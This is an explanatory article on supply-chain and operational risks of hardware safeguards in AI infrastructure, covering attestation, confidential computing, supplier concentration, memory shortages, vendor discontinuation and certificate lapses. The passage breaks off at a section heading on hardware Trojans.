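# Supply-chain and operational risks of hardware-based safeguards in AI systems

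## What hardware safeguards do and whom they rely on

A hardware safeguard is a protection that depends on a physical component, such as a security circuit, a secure processor or a safety controller. AI systems contain many of them. The servers behind a chatbot check digital signatures on their low-level software when they start. Some processors keep a customer's data encrypted while they compute on it. Some chips can provide evidence to an outsider of what they are, and a few schemes try to establish where they are. In a factory, a robot arm has a red button that cuts power to its motors regardless of what its software is doing.

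One firm designs a hardware safeguard component, and often another manufactures it. Others load its secret keys or settings, ship it, and eventually repair or discard it. Supply-chain risks arise before or during delivery and include fake, altered or unavailable parts. Operational risks arise after delivery, when a part breaks, a key leaks, or nobody installs an available update. The severity of these risks depends on what the safeguard does and whom it relies on to act properly.

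### Four families of safeguard

Before the operating system loads, a device runs firmware, the low-level software stored in the device itself. Whoever can replace the firmware controls everything that loads after it. Secure boot protects the start-up process by running each piece of software only if its digital signature is valid. A small program that the manufacturer has fixed permanently in the chip checks the signature on the next program, which checks the one after that, until the whole system is running. Nothing checks the first program, and every later check relies on it without being able to verify it. Engineers call this program, or the chip that holds it, the root of trust. The vendor creates the signatures with a secret signing key, which it has to guard.

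Google's servers use Titan, a chip Google designed, which Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) describe in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* as the root of trust for the whole fleet. AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models such as data-centre GPUs, have a similar arrangement inside. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces the order of these checks in Nvidia's H100 GPU, relying partly on a forum post by an Nvidia engineer. On boards that carry it, a controller made by Microchip first checks the firmware of the GPU's security processor, so a safeguard that most people would think of as Nvidia's can begin with another company's part. Permanent code inside the GPU then checks the same firmware again.

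Isolation in use protects data while a processor is working on them. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but a processor has to decrypt data to work on them, and whoever runs the machine can then normally read them. Confidential computing processes data inside a hardware-isolated, encrypted area that the machine's operator should not be able to read. On AMD and Intel server processors, this area is a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that never reaches the hypervisor, the cloud firm's software that runs the virtual machines. Nvidia extended the idea to GPUs with the H100. On the newer Blackwell generation, the encryption also covers the links between processor and GPU and among GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell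 GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Confidential computing can protect both the user's prompt and the model owner's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would run some requests from iPhones and Macs on Google's servers, inside an isolated area built from Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan chip. It planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

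Another group of safeguards serves parties with no access to the machine, such as a government, an auditor or the chip's maker. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls these hardware-enabled mechanisms, which it defines as secure components in AI chips or related hardware that help to verify compliance or restrict use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) collects ideas for such mechanisms, including chips that report how much computation a training run used and chips that stop working without a valid licence. For AI accelerators, most of these mechanisms are still only proposals.

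Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service, is already in use and covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that some overseas cloud providers must use it so that US Commerce Department auditors can see which chips the providers hold and where, as CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported. By Nvidia's description, a program on the customer's machine collects readings, and the company's attestation service checks the GPU's integrity. The identity check can rely on a key inside the chip, but the location check cannot, because GPU attestation carries no information about where a machine is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, citing TechCrunch, adds that the tool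 cannot find smuggled chips by itself. Smugglers would presumably not install it.

That case shows that outside checks differ from other safeguards because the chip's owner may be the adversary and has physical access to the chip. CNAS notes that commercial mechanisms are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with such access.

The remaining family of safeguards is much older than AI and protects people from physical injury. In a fenced industrial robot cell, an interlock on the gate stops the arm when somebody opens it. A watchdog timer forces a stop or a restart if the control software hangs and fails to reset it in time. A safety controller, which is a separate and deliberately simple computer, usually with duplicated circuits, reads the gate switch, the red emergency stop button and the speed sensors. It cuts motor power if the gate opens, somebody presses the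 button or the speed crosses a limit. These safeguards work the same way whether a fixed program or a neural network steers the arm, which is much of their appeal.

Designers of a hardware safeguard have to choose what happens when it breaks. A safeguard fails closed if the system then stops, and fails open if the system carries on unprotected. Stopping is nearly always right for a robot behind a fence, but a sudden loss of power is dangerous in a car at motorway speed, so the car's hardware has to keep enough working to steer and brake. These safeguards also rely on the honesty of the integrator who sets the speed limits and of the shift worker who could bridge an annoying gate switch with a piece of wire.

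### Why not do it in software?

A cloud firm can run a program to check whether a server's software is unmodified, but because it controls the machine, it can alter the program or its result. A second program to check the first would have the same weakness. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the confidential-computing vendor Confidential.ai, a hypervisor can normally pause or copy a customer's virtual machine, read and write its memory, and control every device it appears to communicate with. Background checks and access logs restrain the firm's staff but do not remove these powers.

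*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 account of its first private AI servers, argues that researchers generally cannot verify an AI service's claim that it does not log certain data. A later version of the service may also start logging that data by accident without anyone outside noticing.

Hardware helps because it can hold code that the machine's controller cannot change and a secret that the controller cannot read. With both, a device can sign a statement that the controller cannot forge. A simpler version of this argument applies to the robot cell, where a separate timer can still act when a program has frozen and cannot report it.

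In principle, homomorphic encryption could replace the hardware, because it lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. It is far too slow for now. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents a private-inference system built from commercially available parts, cites one such method that runs at about 0.2 tokens (word fragments) per second, and puts human reading speed at about 5. Confidential computing reduces speed only slightly when engineers configure it well. Asad and Grunseid, who also work for Confidential.ai, measured a loss of 1 to 3 percent when eight-GPU Blackwell servers answered prompts.

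The larger drawback is that outsiders can hardly inspect the component. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct Nvidia's design from patents, driver code and intercepted messages. An Nvidia talk and Nvidia's patents were inconsistent about which of the GPU's internal processors performs attestation. Acting as a hostile host, the team also read the H100's entire 16-megabyte window of control registers. With confidential mode on, 99.78 percent of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned values, and public documentation doesn't explain all of them. These values aren't evidence of a vulnerability, but a customer who wants to know what they all do has to ask Nvidia.

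Hardware is also hard to change. A vendor can correct software in days, but permanent boot code and factory-set secrets cannot be changed during the life of the chip. Asad and colleagues describe a case in which researchers exploited a flaw in the boot code of an early generation of AMD's confidential processors, extracted the chip's root secret and could then forge its attestations. O'Gara and colleagues argue that lead times for new hardware mechanisms are so long that researchers have to develop them before governments know whether they will want them.

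### One attestation, step by step

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about what hardware it is and what software it has loaded. The verifier is the party or service that checks the statement and decides whether to trust the device. Suppose a user wants to send a private prompt to a language model on a rented server but does not trust the firm that runs it. The server has an AMD processor and an H100, the combination that Gu and colleagues tested.

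It begins with measurement, while the virtual machine is still loading. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate computer on the same piece of silicon, goes through the initial memory page by page and computes a running fingerprint, as Asad and colleagues explain:

$$D_{i+1} = \text{SHA-384}\big(D_i,\ \text{SHA-384}(\text{page}_i),\ \text{address}_i,\ \text{type}_i,\ \text{permissions}_i\big)$$

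SHA-384 is a hash function that turns any input into a 48-byte value, and nobody can feasibly find a second input with the same value. Each hash feeds into the next, so altering one byte or reordering the pages changes the final value, which is called the measurement. The measurement covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the first files and the start-up settings. It does not cover anything that loads after boot, which would normally include the model's weights, unless the measured software checks them. It also does not detect an attacker who breaks in later. The GPU separately records hashes of its own firmware and configuration.

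The user relies here on AMD and Nvidia to have built the measuring parts correctly, and on the author of the measured software. A measurement identifies a program but does not show whether it is trustworthy, so software with a back door still gets a valid measurement.

The software inside the virtual machine then generates a private key, which stays in encrypted memory, and a matching public key. It passes a hash of the public key to the Secure Processor, which copies the hash into a 64-byte field of the report and signs the whole report with the device key. A device key is a secret key that is either placed in the chip at manufacture or derived from one that was. AMD's chips derive theirs from factory-set secrets and the current firmware version, so a firmware update produces a new key. The H100 similarly derives its key from its secret and measurements of its firmware.

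This step relies on the factory to have installed the secrets properly and kept no copies. It also relies on people with physical access to the server not to tamper with the chip, because physical attacks fall outside AMD's threat model, the list of attackers and attacks a safeguard is designed to withstand. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that this is odd. The cloud firm usually owns the building as well as the hypervisor, so the design protects against the firm's software while relying on the firm to prevent physical attacks.

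A signature is useful only if the verifier knows whose key made it, which certificates establish. AMD's root key signs a key for each processor family, which in turn signs a certificate for each chip at each firmware version. Nvidia's chain has five certificates, from the company's root down to the individual GPU. The verifier has to carry its own copy of the root certificate, because a network attacker could substitute a fake if the verifier downloaded the root along with everything else. The verifier also checks with the manufacturer whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked, meaning that verifiers should no longer accept it.

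The user depends on the staff who guard two companies' root keys and the staff who keep the certificate servers running. If those servers go down, uncompromised machines may fail the check, or a hurried operator may switch the check off.

Most of the judgement is left to the verifier, because a valid chain establishes only that genuine hardware produced the report. The verifier then has to compare the measurement with a published value, confirm that debugging is off, reject old firmware, and check for a fresh random number so that an old report can't be replayed. In the *OpenPcc* prototype, which pairs the H100 with an Intel processor instead of AMD's, Intel's attestation service examines the evidence from both chips and signs a single token, which the user's own program then checks. The program's policy accepts a platform whose status is "OutOfDate", so a server with old firmware would pass.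 That may be sensible in a prototype, but it shows that the safeguard depends heavily on policy settings that few users will read.

At this point, users have to trust the verification service, whoever wrote the policy, and whoever published the expected values. Nvidia publishes the values for the GPU's firmware, and the service provider usually publishes those for the server's software. Outsiders can check the provider's values only if they can rebuild the same software byte for byte from public source code. *OpenPcc* found that Apple had published part of what this requires, while Google and Anthropic had published neither source code nor binaries.

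The last step is to release the data key. The user's program checks that the public key it received matches the hash in the signed report, which stops an attacker in the middle from forwarding an honest server's report with their own key. Each side then computes the same session key from its own private key and the other's public key, so the session key never crosses the network, and the user's program encrypts the prompt. According to Asad and Grunseid, the GPU inside the server also releases its session keys only after its attestation chain validates. The server decrypts the prompt, runs the model, encrypts the answer and wipes its working memory. In the *OpenPcc* prototype, a full attestation took about two seconds and the user's checks about 1.5 milliseconds, so the system reuses each token until it expires after about five minutes.

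Software does the wiping, so the user has to trust that its author wrote it to wipe as promised. The user also has to trust the author of the program on their own device. Google Cloud supplies a client-side kit that developers build into the application. The service provider often writes that application, and unless someone independent inspects it, the user still has to trust the provider, which the procedure was meant to make unnecessary.

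With these safeguards, the user no longer has to trust the hypervisor, the cloud's administrators or the other customers on the machine. Asad and colleagues describe this as trading trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one, the chip maker. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* lists others the user must still trust, including network operators and the systems that monitor prompts for abuse.

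People in the field disagree about whether the chip maker may also run the service. *OpenPcc* objects that in Apple's original design the operator and the root of trust are essentially the same party, so an insider at Apple could undermine both. Apple's extension to Google's servers partly addresses this. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple says the attestation rests on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. This improves protection against one bad vendor but does less against a weakness that both vendors share, and Apple still decides which software its devices accept.

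### From design to disposal

The attestation rested on the assumption that the chip was genuine, intact and correctly set up. *Hardware Security*, a programme page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a supply chain in which many companies contribute designs and raw materials, and manufacture, test, package and distribute the hardware, followed by maintenance and disposal. Each stage can introduce different problems. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry made during design or manufacture. A counterfeit part is a component whose origin, age, grade or identity somebody has deliberately misrepresented.

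| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out the circuit, often with blocks licensed from other firms | Errors that no update can reach; a Trojan hidden in a licensed block |
| Fabrication | A foundry produces the silicon | A Trojan added to the layout; too few plants able to do the work |
| Packaging | A plant tests the chip and encloses it, often with memory | Rejected chips leave the plant and reach the market; capacity runs short |
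| Key installation | The maker sets the secret and issues a certificate | Someone copies the secret; records mix up chips and keys |
| Board and server assembly | A contractor mounts the chip beside others and loads firmware | Counterfeit parts; unwanted extra parts; debugging left on |
| Shipping | Carriers and resellers move the server | Theft, diversion to a forbidden buyer, tampering on the way |
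| Operation | The server runs for years | Firmware flaws, expired certificates, attacks by people on site |
| Repair | A technician swaps a part | An unvetted spare; a new identity that the verifier rejects |
| Disposal | A recycler takes the machine | Secrets still in the chip; used parts resold as new |

In practice, these stages can overlap. Keys may be installed during testing, in a plant that the chip's designer does not own. A safety controller in a robot cell usually goes through the same stages, but the integrator typically loads it on site, mostly with limits such as a maximum speed. A wrong limit is as dangerous in a robot cell as a leaked key is for a server.

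Some operators try to cover the middle of the table. Apple takes high-resolution images of the components of its own AI servers before sealing each machine and arming a tamper switch. When a server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again against independent records while an outside observer watches. The server gets a certificate only after these checks. For the Google machines, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the hardware in the fleet.

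Checks like these can catch a swapped or added component. They are much worse at catching a fault in the original design, because the fault appears in every chip of that type and in the reference image. They also require a budget like Apple's. A hospital that rents one confidential server, or a workshop with one robot, mostly has to trust the supplier about the earlier stages.

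## Dependence on a few suppliers, shortages and discontinued parts

Most hardware safeguards depend on parts that few companies make. A hospital or workshop therefore has few alternatives if it doubts its supplier, the part runs out of stock, or the maker discontinues it.

### Who makes the parts

Most firms that design advanced chips pay a foundry, a contract manufacturer, to produce them. Intel is the main exception among the firms relevant here, because it makes many of its own server processors. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took a record 72.5 percent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), citing the market researcher TrendForce. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives Samsung 5.9 percent, China's SMIC 5.4 percent, and the ten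 largest foundries together 96.5 percent. These shares include old and simple chips, so they probably understate TSMC's share of the most advanced ones. TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre lines, which produce processors for AI servers, were running at full capacity.

AI accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked close to the processor to move data quickly. Three firms supply nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix took about 50 percent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent (figures are rounded), according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). Samsung had gained twelve points in three months, so orders can move quickly, but only among the same three companies. Ordinary DRAM, the working memory in servers, phones and industrial controllers, is nearly as concentrated. The Korea Times'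 *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) reports shares of 38 percent for Samsung, 29 for SK hynix, 21 for Micron and 9 for China's CXMT.

The accelerator and its memory then go through advanced packaging, which mounts them side by side on a common base. TSMC also does much of this work, so a customer who has secured wafers may still have to wait for packaging. This delays any safeguard built into the accelerator, such as the H100's attestation circuit, which isn't sold separately.

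Confidential computing for AI has the fewest vendors. The processor usually comes from Intel or AMD and the GPU from Nvidia. In Intel's design, its TDX technology covers the processor and an extension called TDX Connect covers the link to the GPU. When Intel described this design, its Xeon 6 processors already supported TDX Connect, but Intel expected the necessary operating systems and devices to be ready only later in 2025. The customer therefore depends on two chip makers and on their schedules aligning. Switching clouds doesn't help much, because Alibaba, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Volcano all offer the same Intel technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

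O'Gara and colleagues see this concentration as useful to governments. They cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at those chips and their few makers would barely affect the rest of the industry. For a buyer, the concentration means that an earthquake, an embargo or a change of plan at one firm can affect all the alternatives at once.

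### How a shortage reaches a safeguard

In 2026, demand from AI data centres exceeded the production of memory. Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 93 to 98 percent in the first quarter alone, according to TrendForce figures reported in September by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. Worldwide DRAM revenue was near $200 billion in the third quarter, 369 percent more than a year earlier. The market researcher Counterpoint attributes the growth mainly to prices and puts the quarter's growth in units shipped at only about 4 percent, as reported in IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026). TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage make up 47 percent of the large cloud firms' capital spending in 2026 and will make up 68 percent in 2027.

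EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives forecasts that prices will rise 10 to 15 percent in the last quarter of 2026 and 0 to 5 percent a quarter by the second half of 2027. Slower price growth doesn't mean that small buyers can get memory. Counterpoint expects the main new DRAM plants to start producing only in 2028.

Forecasts of near-term DRAM supply differ. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two to three quarters. TrendForce, as reported in 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026), expected total shipments to keep growing in the fourth quarter. Both could be right if cloud firms with long contracts absorb the growth and everyone else gets less. Flash storage already shows that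 pattern, as Kioxia has allocated all of its 2027 capacity and SanDisk has sold about two-thirds of its fiscal 2028 shipments to eight customers, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in Q3 2026* (2026).

CNA's best-documented cases are phone and laptop makers, but makers of robot controllers and network equipment buy from the same market. In July, Han (2026), in *Enterprise SSD shortage lifts DDR4 8Gb 3Q26 contract prices*, found that older memory types were also getting more expensive, which affected networking gear and industrial devices.

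A small manufacturer first needs an allocation, the share of output that a chip maker reserves for a customer. The head of Fairphone, a Dutch phone maker, told CNA that a firm without one cannot get chips at any price. Framework, an American laptop maker, can't afford a stockpile, so it places non-cancellable orders well before it knows the price, delivery date or quantity.

A manufacturer that still cannot get enough parts may turn to resellers it has never dealt with. Counterfeit parts become more common during shortages, and Jolla, a Finnish phone maker, tests samples from every batch of memory to check that the chips are new and not refurbished. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT could make up some of the shortfall in memory, but US lawmakers asked in July 2026 for a ban on Chinese memory (Shilov, 2026, *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China*).

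Manufacturers and customers also substitute parts. Jolla designed two versions of its main board so that it can use either a combined memory-and-storage package or separate chips. Framework's customers now fit memory salvaged from older machines. This is reasonable in a laptop, but an assessor approves a safety controller's design with particular parts in it. Somebody has to show that a substitute fails as predictably as the original before the approval can carry over.

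Large firms redesign for the same reason. Nvidia was reportedly considering memory stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 for its Rubin Ultra GPU (IT之家, *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*, 2026). Each GPU would have a third less memory, but the same supply of memory chips could in theory equip 50 percent more GPUs. With each new variant, the vendor must test the safeguards in another configuration, and verifiers must keep another set of expected values.

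Certification is often the slowest step. FIPS 140 is the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the units of software or hardware that do a product's encryption. Hurst (2026) explains in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that a certificate covers the specific environments a laboratory tested, and that adding another takes a separate submission. An Intel network-card module waited 250 days for its review to begin and spent at least 341 days on the official list of modules in process, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. Shortages can also slow chip testing. Wang (2026) reports in *Chip test equipment makers hit by FPGA, CPU supply crunch* that makers of test machines were waiting much longer for the processors and programmable chips the machines contain.

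### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips for cars and industrial equipment. The Chinese firm Wingtech bought 80 percent of it at the end of 2019. In September 2025, the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia's management, saying it wanted to stop the company from moving operations to China. The dispute became a supply problem in October, when Beijing blocked exports of Nexperia chips packaged in the Chinese city of Dongguan.

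That plant had handled about 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Carmakers soon ran short of parts. CNews' *Китай наносит ответный удар* (2026) reports that China relaxed the ban for civilian goods in November 2025, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. The same Russian report says that the shortage of these very cheap parts later pushed the European Union to consider suspending new sanctions on Yangjie, a Chinese chip maker.

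The export ban lasted weeks, but Nexperia remains split more than a year later. A Chinese court froze up to $300 million of its assets in 2026. In November 2026, Nexperia sued Wingtech and its founder, and Wingtech put the claim at $2 billion, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*. The Chinese side began looking for other sources of transistor wafers in late 2025. A change of wafer supplier may be the longer-lasting problem for engineers who certify brake controllers or emergency-stop circuits, because a chip with a different wafer inside has to be tested as a new part even if its part number is the same.

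The AI boom is tightening supply of the same parts. Nexperia's interim chief executive said in November 2026 that the firm was "totally oversubscribed" because competitors had moved capacity away from simple chips. The head of STMicroelectronics added that some foundries and packaging firms were withdrawing from mainstream technology (CNA, *Chipmakers warn AI demand is creating bottlenecks in automotive supply chain*). *Beyond GPUs* (Chen, 2026) reports that Murata, the largest maker of the small ceramic capacitors on circuit boards, planned to raise prices by 10 to 40 percent from July for parts used in AI servers and high-end cars. AI servers therefore compete for capacity with the controllers that keep robots and cars from injuring people, and the servers bring higher margins.

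None of these accounts describes a manufacturer leaving out a safeguard to keep production going. The reported harms were delay and cost. A shortage could plausibly lead to weaker protection, and each step in that process has happened somewhere, but there is no evidence of all the steps occurring in one product.

### Why two of the same part buy little

Engineers often guard against failure by duplicating a part. A robot's safety controller, for example, has duplicate circuits, either of which can cut the power. Duplication works well only if the circuits fail for different reasons.

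Suppose that each of two channels fails with probability *p* over some period, and that a fraction *b* of those failures comes from a cause that hits both, such as a design error or a bad batch. The shared cause occurs with probability *b·p* and takes out both channels at once. The other failures occur independently, with probability *(1−b)·p* in each channel, so the chance that both happen is the square of that. Added together:

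$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx b\,p + \big((1-b)\,p\big)^2$$

With *p* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.009² = 0.000081, for a total of about 0.0011. Fully independent channels would fail together with probability 0.0001, so a double failure is about eleven times as likely when a tenth of the failures are shared.

| Shared fraction *b* | Probability that both fail (*p* = 0.01) | Compared with independent channels |
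|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00010 | 1 time |
| 0.01 | 0.00020 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 0.00108 | 11 times |
| 0.5 | 0.00503 | 50 times |
| 1 | 0.01000 | 100 times (the second channel is useless) |

Adding a third identical channel lowers the probability only from 0.00108 to 0.00100 if the shared cause hits all three, because the shared term doesn't shrink. Using better parts to halve *p* only roughly halves the risk, whereas it would cut the risk to a quarter if the channels were independent.

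For shortages and discontinuation, *b* is close to 1 when both channels use the same part, since both lose their supply at the same time. Using different brands doesn't always lower it. AMD and Nvidia, for example, both rely on TSMC to make their advanced chips. Pairing their chips may give a low *b* for software flaws, because different teams write the firmware, but a high *b* for a stoppage in Taiwan.

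The formula describes failures by chance, but an attacker who breaks one channel will try the same method on the other. It also assumes that one working channel is enough. In a confidential AI server, the processor and the GPU both hold the user's decrypted data, so a break in either one exposes the data. If each breaks independently with probability 0.01, the chance of exposure is about 0.02. Apple's requirement of two independent roots of trust for its servers does fit this assumption, because an attacker must defeat both to pass off a fake machine.

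A second supplier costs money every year because the buyer has to qualify two parts, follow two streams of firmware updates and train staff on both. Smaller orders to each supplier may also weaken the buyer's claim to an allocation. If *p* is an annual figure and the second supplier lowers *b* from 0.1 to 0.01, the probability of a double failure falls by about 0.0009 a year. At an extra $1,000 a year per machine, that reduction alone covers the expense only where a double failure would cost more than about $1.1 million. A double failure could easily cost that much in a robot that works beside people, but probably wouldn't in a server that can fail closed and restart. A second supplier also protects against shortages, and that protection may be worth more in a year like 2026.

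Using the same checking software for different suppliers' hardware saves some of the cost, but it means a single failure can again affect them all. Intel's verification service, for example, has a preview version that also checks AMD's confidential virtual machines on Microsoft's cloud, according to Intel's *What's New*. A customer with both brands could use the service to check both, but would then be unable to check either if it went down.

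### When the vendor stops

Software Guard Extensions (SGX), Intel's older form of confidential computing, protects a selected part of one application, called an enclave, even from the operating system. In October 2026, Intel announced that its Diamond Rapids server processors would be the last to include SGX and that it would concentrate on TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. Intel will keep providing security updates for existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. Both technologies have had security flaws, but according to Tom's Hardware, Intel attributed the decision to customer demand and did not cite security.

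Anyone whose application relies on an enclave has to migrate. Diamond Rapids is due in 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *Intel Xeon 7 ‘Diamond Rapids’ CPUs officially launching in 2027*), and the next generation, Coral Rapids, is planned for 2028 (TweakTown, 2026). Customers who always buy the newest server therefore have about two years to do so, and those who keep their machines have roughly four to six.

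Migrating the code is fairly easy because TDX can run existing software with few changes. Showing that the migrated system is secure is harder, because an enclave can be small enough for one team to inspect line by line, while a virtual machine contains an operating system. The verifier has to decide whether to accept the measurement of a much larger body of software, and a flaw anywhere in the operating system may expose the data.

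Intel had already closed one of the services that made SGX useful, the verifier for Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID). EPID gave each processor a signing key that belonged to a group, a design meant for PCs and workstations where privacy mattered. Intel ran the verifier itself, as its developer portal explains, and shut it down on 2 April 2025, according to its *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID*. Intel had restricted the test environment on 29 September 2024, according to its *End of Life Announcement*, so developers who had waited until then had about six months left, with limited testing.

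Every service that checked enclaves through EPID had to switch to another method. Intel offered a commercial hosted service, Trust Authority, and Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), components that let customers check attestations themselves. Intel's support staff told a developer on its forum, who had already accepted some loss of privacy from the change, that service providers using DCAP have to build their own attestation service. Newer processors support only DCAP, and many of the older ones were past the end of their servicing life. Software on an old PC could still run in an enclave after 2 April, but a remote party could no longer have Intel verify it.

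Firms that moved to DCAP, the recommended replacement, still face deadlines. Intel retired two older versions of the interface that supplies SGX certificates, after extending the date from October 2025 to 30 April 2026 (Scott_R_Intel, *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*). Intel also expects to end service updates for the Windows version of DCAP by the end of 2026, while the Linux version continues. A firm that moved a Windows service from EPID to DCAP in spring 2025 may therefore face a second migration less than two years later.

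### The lapse of FIPS 140-2 certificates

A safeguard can also lose its approval while it still works and its maker still sells it. On 22 September 2026, every certificate under FIPS 140-2, the older version of the cryptographic standard, moved to a historical list. US agencies may keep using modules with these certificates in existing systems but should not choose them for new ones.

According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, the US government approved the replacement, FIPS 140-3, in March 2019, and laboratories could submit modules under it from September 2020. Vendors therefore had six years to switch, but the reviewers couldn't keep up. In July 2026, two months before the lapse, FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, counted 285 modules under review, 234 still in laboratories and 614 vendors that had finished.

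FedRAMP offered cloud providers three choices: switch to a module that already had the new certificate, keep the old module, or install the new one before its approval arrived. Providers that chose either of the last two had to record it as an open vulnerability, although an old module with an unpatched flaw poses a different risk from a newer one awaiting approval.

Hardware safeguards were in the queue as well. The Luna T-Series from Thales, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, was certified in July 2026 and became the first American-made device of its kind to reach Level 3 of the new FIPS 140-3 standard, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Thales TCT Luna T-Series HSMs Secure FIPS 140-3 Validation*. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) listed 181 modules still waiting at the end of November. They included key-storage devices from Entrust and Thales, an encrypted SK hynix drive that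 had been pending since August 2025, and an STMicroelectronics Trusted Platform Module, a small chip that holds keys and records what a computer loads at start-up. NIST isn't necessarily to blame for each delay, because a laboratory has to pay a fee before review begins.

Recertification can also delay improvements. In April 2025, OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. It received a certificate covering them about 19 months later, in November 2026, and Hurst points out that product makers then still had to package and test the certified code. By December, only 23 of the 854 module records under FIPS 140-3 covered the main new algorithms, and six of those were hardware key-storage devices. Because the rules require approved code, a regulated customer may have to run the older algorithms longer than an unregulated one.

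New certificates also expire. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) lists the certificate for the Go programming language's cryptographic module as valid until 12 November 2031, five years after its issue. A device in service for fifteen years would need three such periods in a row.

### Short-lived chips in long-lived machines

Data-centre operators typically replace AI accelerators within a few years, while vehicles and medical devices often stay in use for ten to fifteen. Intel's support for SGX into the early 2030s is ample by data-centre standards, but a hospital that installs a scanner with an Intel Diamond Rapids processor in 2027 and keeps it until 2042 could spend about a decade without security updates for SGX.

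When a chip is discontinued, makers of long-lived machines usually make a last-time buy, ordering enough parts before the chip maker's final order date to cover the remaining years of production and repair. Suppose a manufacturer has 10,000 devices in the field, expects 1 percent of the chips to fail each year and has to support the devices for 12 years. It needs about 1,200 spares. Random variation would change that number by only a few dozen, but if the real failure rate is 2 percent, the manufacturer needs twice as many. The size of the order therefore depends mostly on a guess about how the chips will age, which nobody can check when placing the order.

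Stockpiles have other drawbacks for security parts. A stockpiled chip keeps its original permanent code, including any flaws found later, and its certificates may expire before anyone installs it. Stockpiling also worsens shortages. Framework's chief executive told CNA that the rush to secure memory in late 2025 made the shortage worse. A manufacturer can reduce its exposure to supply problems by putting the safeguard on a replaceable module with a standard connector, but it then has to certify the new module and protect the connector from tampering.

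Short chip lifetimes help by limiting how long a hardware flaw matters. If an operator replaces an equal share of its chips each year over four years, and new chips no longer have the flaw, half of the flawed chips are gone after two years and all of them after four. With a fifteen-year cycle, 73 percent would still be running after four years. Fast turnover also brings new safeguards into service sooner, including any mechanisms discussed by O'Gara and colleagues that vendors adopt.

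The advantage is real for operators that get new hardware first, but weaker for others. Each new generation introduces circuits with undiscovered flaws, and chips that one operator retires may stay in use with another. Shortages also delay replacement. An operator that can't get memory or new accelerators until 2028 will probably keep its old accelerators, flaws included, for longer than it planned.

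## Malicious changes to a chip's design or manufacture

A customer with only one or two possible suppliers also has to accept whatever those suppliers put into their chips. The worst case is a hardware Trojan, a malicious change that is already in the chip when it arrives.

Hardware safeguards are especially exposed to malicious changes because later checks don't cover the circuits. A security processor with a Trojan still has its genuine device key and certificate, so it passes attestation. The vendor also can't remove the Trojan's transistors with an update.

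### Trigger and payload

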